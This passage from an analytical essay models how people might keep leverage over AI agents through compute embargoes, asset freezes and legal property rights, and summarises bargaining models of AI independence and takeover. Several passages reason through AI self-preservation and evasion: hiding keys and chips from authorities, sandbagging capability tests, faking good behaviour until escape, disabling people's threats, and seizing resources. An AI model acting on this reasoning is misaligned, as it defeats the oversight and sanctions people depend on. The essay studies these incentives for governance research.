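Under the embargo described earlier, the trading agent pays 60% more for compute. If payment companies also closed the accounts that most of its customers pay into, it would keep only $5,000 of its $14,000 monthly income. The table shows the effect of each measure alone and of both together.

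| Income the agent keeps | Compute bill | Monthly shortfall | How long $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $16,000 | $2,000 | 25 months |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 10 months |
| $5,000 | $16,000 | $11,000 | About 4½ months |

The last column applies only if the agent has also moved its $50,000 reserve out of the payment company's reach. If the company still holds the reserve and freezes it, the agent cannot pay its next bill in full. The $5,000 might also be frozen if customers pay it in USDC.

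To support itself on $5,000 a month, the agent would have to do the same work with less than a third of the compute, or wait for the price of compute to fall by more than two thirds. Its reserve gives it only a few months for either to happen.

A person could also cover an agent's losses. The agents that failed to cover their own costs in 2026 kept running because their owners paid for them, and Truth Terminal attracted donors. A sender who makes an agent unprofitable may still have to persuade the people funding it to stop.

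### What the law says about AI ownership

An AI system cannot currently own the money in its wallet. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it treats AI systems as objects, which hold no rights or duties. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. Salib and Goldstein favour giving AI systems property rights, but no legislature has done so.

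Courts have taken a similar view of intellectual property. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an AI system could not be named as the inventor on a patent. A US appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an AI system could not be the author of a copyrighted work, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

If an AI system makes a company's daily decisions, the company still owns its property, and a court can penalise the company as usual. Wu identifies a harder case, in which an anonymous developer releases an agent on decentralised infrastructure and regulators cannot find anyone to hold responsible.

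A court may still be able to take an AI agent's money. Alexander and colleagues explain that courts can bring a case against property itself when its owner is absent or unknown, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). The ruling binds everyone with a claim to the property. In October 2025, US prosecutors used this kind of case to seek the forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion and already in government custody. To take an agent's bitcoin, the government would first have to obtain the key. If the agent had hidden the only copy, it could keep spending the money despite having no legal right to it.

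## What happens to leverage when AI systems own assets and need people less

An AI system that owned assets would have better alternatives if someone withheld its compute, because it could pay more for compute or run on its own chips. It would also have more to lose, as long as a court or a company could take its assets away. Few agents earned enough in 2026 to save anything, so neither effect has had much chance to appear.

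The trading agent shows how the two effects compare over twelve months. It starts with $50,000. If it complies, it earns $4,000 a month and ends the year with $98,000. Under the embargo with a 60% markup, it loses $2,000 a month and ends with $26,000, which gives the sender $72,000 of leverage. If the markup is only 10%, the agent still makes $3,000 a month and ends with $86,000, so leverage falls to $12,000.

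Those figures assume that the agent has moved its reserve out of the payment company's reach. If the company still holds the reserve and can freeze it permanently, the agent ends the year with $36,000 at the 10% markup, so leverage is $62,000. At the 60% markup, the agent could not pay its first bill in full, so it would have to stop and would lose everything.

| Evasion markup | Leverage if the reserve is out of reach | Leverage if the sender can also freeze it |
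|---|---|---|
| 60% | $72,000 | $98,000 |
| 10% | $12,000 | $62,000 |

As compute becomes easier to get elsewhere, the sender depends more on assets it can take. At the 10% markup, the reserve provides about four fifths of the leverage. Suppose the agent could gain $6,000 once from false reviews, and would forfeit it if caught. Deterring the agent requires a 33% chance of detection when leverage is $12,000, but only about 9% when leverage is $62,000.

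Savings that the sender cannot reach let the agent hold out longer against an embargo, though the embargo costs it just as much. After five more years of acting honestly, the agent would have $290,000, enough to bear a loss of $2,000 a month for twelve years instead of 25 months. Compute would probably get cheaper in that time. If the payment company could freeze those savings, each extra dollar would instead add a dollar to the company's leverage.

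An agent that buys its own chips has less need of a compute supplier. People can still disconnect or seize chips in an ordinary data centre. A company could freeze the agent's money in minutes, but if the agent spends it on chips and an accomplice hides them, the police have to find them.

### Proposals to let AI systems own property

Besides property and contract rights, Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to sue people who harm them. In their example, an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma if there is no court. Buyer and seller each get 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A court that makes the cheat pay damages cuts the cheat's payoff to 2, so both sides prefer to keep the bargain. No court could enforce a promise not to start a war this way, because the winner could abolish the court.

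Repeated sales could still keep the peace. In the conflict game, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. Each sale is worth 3, so 1,667 sales are worth 5,001. If both sides expect more sales than that, both do better by staying at peace.

This calculation values a sale next year as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later sales would generally just increase the number needed, but with enough discounting, no number of sales is enough. If each sale is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that trades daily would therefore have to value a reward a year away at 80% or more of the same reward now. Many AIs might be that patient. But if a patient AI saw a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that people would cancel its rights, trade would be worth only about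 3,000 to it, and a surprise attack would look better.

If AIs own property, courts could also take it as punishment. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts could fine an AI in proportion to its offence, or bar it from some kinds of business as they might a dishonest lawyer. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. Fines for these offences should reflect how much the act would have helped the AI escape control, since it may not have done any harm yet.

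Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI people had some chance of defeating could use its earnings to become too strong to defeat, then stop trading and attack. They still think ownership rights would reduce the risk on balance, largely because their model makes war almost certain without those rights. If that assumption is wrong and people could have kept control of the AI anyway, the rights would mainly have made it richer.

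Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further and proposes that an AI own its weights, the numbers that make up its model, and the compute it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, just as nobody may take a person's organs, and deleting the AI would be a crime. Sekatskaya argues that an AI threatened with deletion learns to fake good behaviour until it can escape, so removing the threat would remove its motive to fake.

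This would rule out sanctions that withhold compute the law counts as necessary. Sekatskaya expects AIs to pay taxes and bear legal liability, so courts could presumably still fine them. If the law protected all of the trading agent's compute, a court could take its $50,000 reserve but could not stop its business. Sanctions would have little effect on an agent with no savings.

Sekatskaya gives several reasons why an AI would keep its side of the bargain. A secure AI would gain little from a risky takeover, rival AIs would help suppress any that tried, and a war could disrupt the supply of chips and electricity. The last reason is the most concrete, but it would weaken as robots took over supplying them. Sekatskaya proposes extending rights gradually, as both sides earn trust. But people could not easily withdraw an inalienable right from an AI that later betrayed their trust.

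*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, questions whether sanctions would work on an AI with its own compute and warns that such a system "might be impossible to deter or threaten". People might still have other ways to threaten it, such as destroying its chips.

### Dependence and imposed costs

Mohseni works out how much leverage people would need over an AI that gives no weight to their welfare. The model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and the AI, and its main result uses three quantities:

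- The *share people need* is the share of resources that would leave them as well off as they were before AI.
- The AI's *independence* is how much it could produce without people, as a fraction of what it could produce with their help.
- *Imposed costs* are what people could make the AI lose if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of its full output.

People can be better off than before AI only if

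share people need < (1 − independence) + imposed costs.

Suppose people need 20% of the resources and the AI is 90% independent, meaning it can produce 90% as much without people's help. With their help and all the resources, it could produce 100. If it leaves people the share they need, it produces 80. If it refuses and keeps everything, it produces 90, so it refuses. A deal is better for the AI only if people can impose a loss of more than 10, or 10% of its full output, when it refuses. If they could impose a loss of 15, refusing would leave it with 75, less than the 80 it would get from the deal.

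The sender has the same two kinds of leverage over the trading agent. At the 10% markup, $12,000 of leverage comes from the agent's dependence on the cloud companies and $50,000 from the cost the sender can impose by freezing the reserve.

In Mohseni's model, an AI can become more capable without becoming harder to bargain with. An AI that could produce 100 with people and 90 alone loses a tenth of its output by doing without them, and it still loses a tenth if both figures grow tenfold. But a loss of fixed size matters less as output grows. Losing 15 is serious for an AI that could produce 100 but trivial for one that could produce 1,000. An off switch would hold its value better, because the expected loss from it would grow with the AI's output. If it had a 15% chance of stopping an AI that could produce 90 alone, it would reduce that AI's output by 13.5 on average. Salib and Goldstein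 also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, because this might hurt AIs much more than people.

AI can also reduce the share people need by making their resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, that share is one divided by the factor by which productivity rises. People need a share of 0.2 if their resources become five times as productive, and only 0.05 if twenty times as productive. In the second case, an AI that is 90% independent would have reason to leave people the share they need without any threat.

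Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people only slightly more than they would have if talks failed, or just enough to keep them working, whichever is more. If people would lose 40% of their former welfare in a conflict, they might have to accept an offer that leaves them much worse off than before AI.

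Leverage that comes only from the power to impose penalties is also precarious. An AI that does not need people would do better without them, so it would have a reason to disable whatever they threaten it with. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable. Today they still depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations, and that dependence may continue if new tasks for people keep appearing.

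### Promises from a target that is growing stronger

The trading agent's leverage figures show why its promise to keep today's terms may be worth little. Suppose its reserve is out of reach and the evasion markup is 60%. It would agree to strict monitoring that costs it $30,000 a year, because refusing would cost it $72,000. If it expects the markup to fall to 10% next year, it can still promise to accept the monitoring then, but refusing would cost it only $12,000, so it would refuse. The sender can work this out in advance, so it has a reason to demand more now or to cut the agent off while a cutoff would still be expensive for the agent.

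Mohseni models the same problem for people and AI as a whole. People and an AI first agree on how to divide the resources. People can then halt AI development and keep that agreement, or let the AI become more capable and bargain again. In an invented example, halting gives people 40 and the AI 60, while continuing could give people 50 and the AI 150. But if people expect the more capable AI to leave them only 20, they will halt. Both sides then get less than they could have, because the AI cannot convince people that it would settle for 150.

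A mechanism that bound the AI to future terms would solve this, but it would have to hold against an AI that might later outwit its enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends building such mechanisms while people can still halt development, because the AI would have more say over the terms later.

Making an AI care somewhat about people does not necessarily help. In one of Mohseni's calculations, people halt the AI's growth in more cases when it is moderately aligned than when it is not aligned at all. This is plausibly because a moderately aligned AI gives them a better deal today, so they have more to lose by letting it grow. They always let it continue only when it is almost perfectly aligned.

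People also need to know when the AI is about to become too strong. If they would halt any AI that seemed highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests. If continued development is worth 100 to it and tests have a 30% chance of exposing the pretence, it gains from hiding its ability as long as it loses less than 70 by doing so. In Mohseni's model, well-intentioned AIs have the same incentive, so catching one hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

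### Thompson's models without sanctions

Thompson asks what might restrain a superintelligence that people cannot sanction at all. Trade would no longer be its best choice, because it could take zinc without paying. It might still choose to take only some of the zinc.

In one model, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. Suppose taking everything gives the local AI 10 this year but drives people away, so that it gets only 4 in every later year. Taking a moderate amount gives it 7 every year. If it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's, it does better by taking the moderate amount. The general condition is

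δ ≥ (10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = 0.5,

where δ is the value it puts on a reward one year away, compared with the same reward now.

The same condition applies when a single AI rules everyone and people have nowhere to go. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so it gets only 4 a year from then on. A patient AI taxes them instead, like a dictator who wants the economy to grow. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backup copies and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected people or a rival to replace it next month would have less reason to be patient. Thompson also warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers recommend, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

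In Thompson's last model, the AI has only one chance to deal with people. People produce just enough to live on and offer to mine extra zinc if the AI pays in advance. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. Suppose the extra zinc would be worth 8 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people and working on something else would be worth 6. The AI pays in advance if it values later delivery at least 75% as much as immediate delivery. The idea comes from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. However, the model assumes the AI cannot take back its payment after delivery, which a sufficiently strong AI could presumably do.

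Withholding future production resembles a sanction imposed in advance, and it doesn't require the power to punish the AI afterwards. But people would have to act together, because if some produced a surplus anyway, the AI could take it without paying.

### If people produce nothing the AI needs

All three models assume that the AI wants what people will produce. Suppose instead that it can mine the zinc itself, but people live on the land above it. It then gets 10 every year if it seizes the land, whether or not people stay, and 7 if it leaves them part of the zinc. Seizing the land is better for the AI however patient it is. Rival AIs offer people little protection, because they gain nothing by attracting workers they don't need, and for the same reason a threat to stop work has no force.

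Mohseni finds a similar limit on what people can gain from competition between AIs. AIs competing to work with people can bid up the share of resources they offer, but no higher than what people's help is worth. That help is worth at most a tenth of the resources when the AIs are 90% independent of people, and at most a hundredth when they are 99% independent.

An AI that needed neither people's work nor their resources might leave them alone. Thompson points out that it would have little reason to steal but could still do serious harm by polluting, and suggests that people might pay it to pollute less. But if it wanted nothing people had, it is unclear what they could pay with. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could pursue its goals without touching their resources. But an AI with open-ended goals would probably want their land and energy, and it could outbid them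 without using force.

A useful partner can fare badly once it is no longer needed. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison with people is limited, since horses owned nothing and could not bargain.

### Comparative advantage

People might remain useful even if AI systems became better at every task. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long. The accountant has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns because she gives up less to prepare them. Thompson uses the same argument to explain why a superintelligence would want human output.

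For an AI system, the scarce resource may be compute rather than time. Suppose a robot can maintain a server using 5 units of compute and 10 units of energy, while a person uses no compute but needs 50 units of energy, mostly for food and housing. Whether the AI chooses the robot or the person depends on how much compute is worth relative to energy.

| Value of a unit of compute | Value of a unit of energy | Cost of the robot | Cost of the person |
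|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | $110 | $50 |
| $2 | $5 | $60 | $250 |

When compute is scarce, an AI hires a person even though a robot would use less energy, but when energy is scarce, it uses the robot. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might then take the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope more capable AIs would find ways around such shortages, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

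Mohseni replies that although comparative advantage means people add something to the AI's output, they might add less than they need to live as well as before. If they add 0.1 and need 0.2, trade alone cannot give them enough. Workers may not even get the 0.1, because they could undercut one another as competing chip suppliers do.

This does not refute the argument for trade. A person who owns a farm and takes a job maintaining servers is better off for having the choice, even if the job pays badly. People end up worse off than before AI only if they also lose some of what they had, such as the farm or the wages they used to earn. Even 0.1 could be plenty if AI made their remaining resources productive enough.

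The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people could live on the income from what they own, as retired people do, if everyone accepted the same law. Someone would have to enforce that law against AI systems that no longer needed people. Mohseni argues that enforcement would have to come either from another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or from a constraint built into the AI, which would be a form of alignment.
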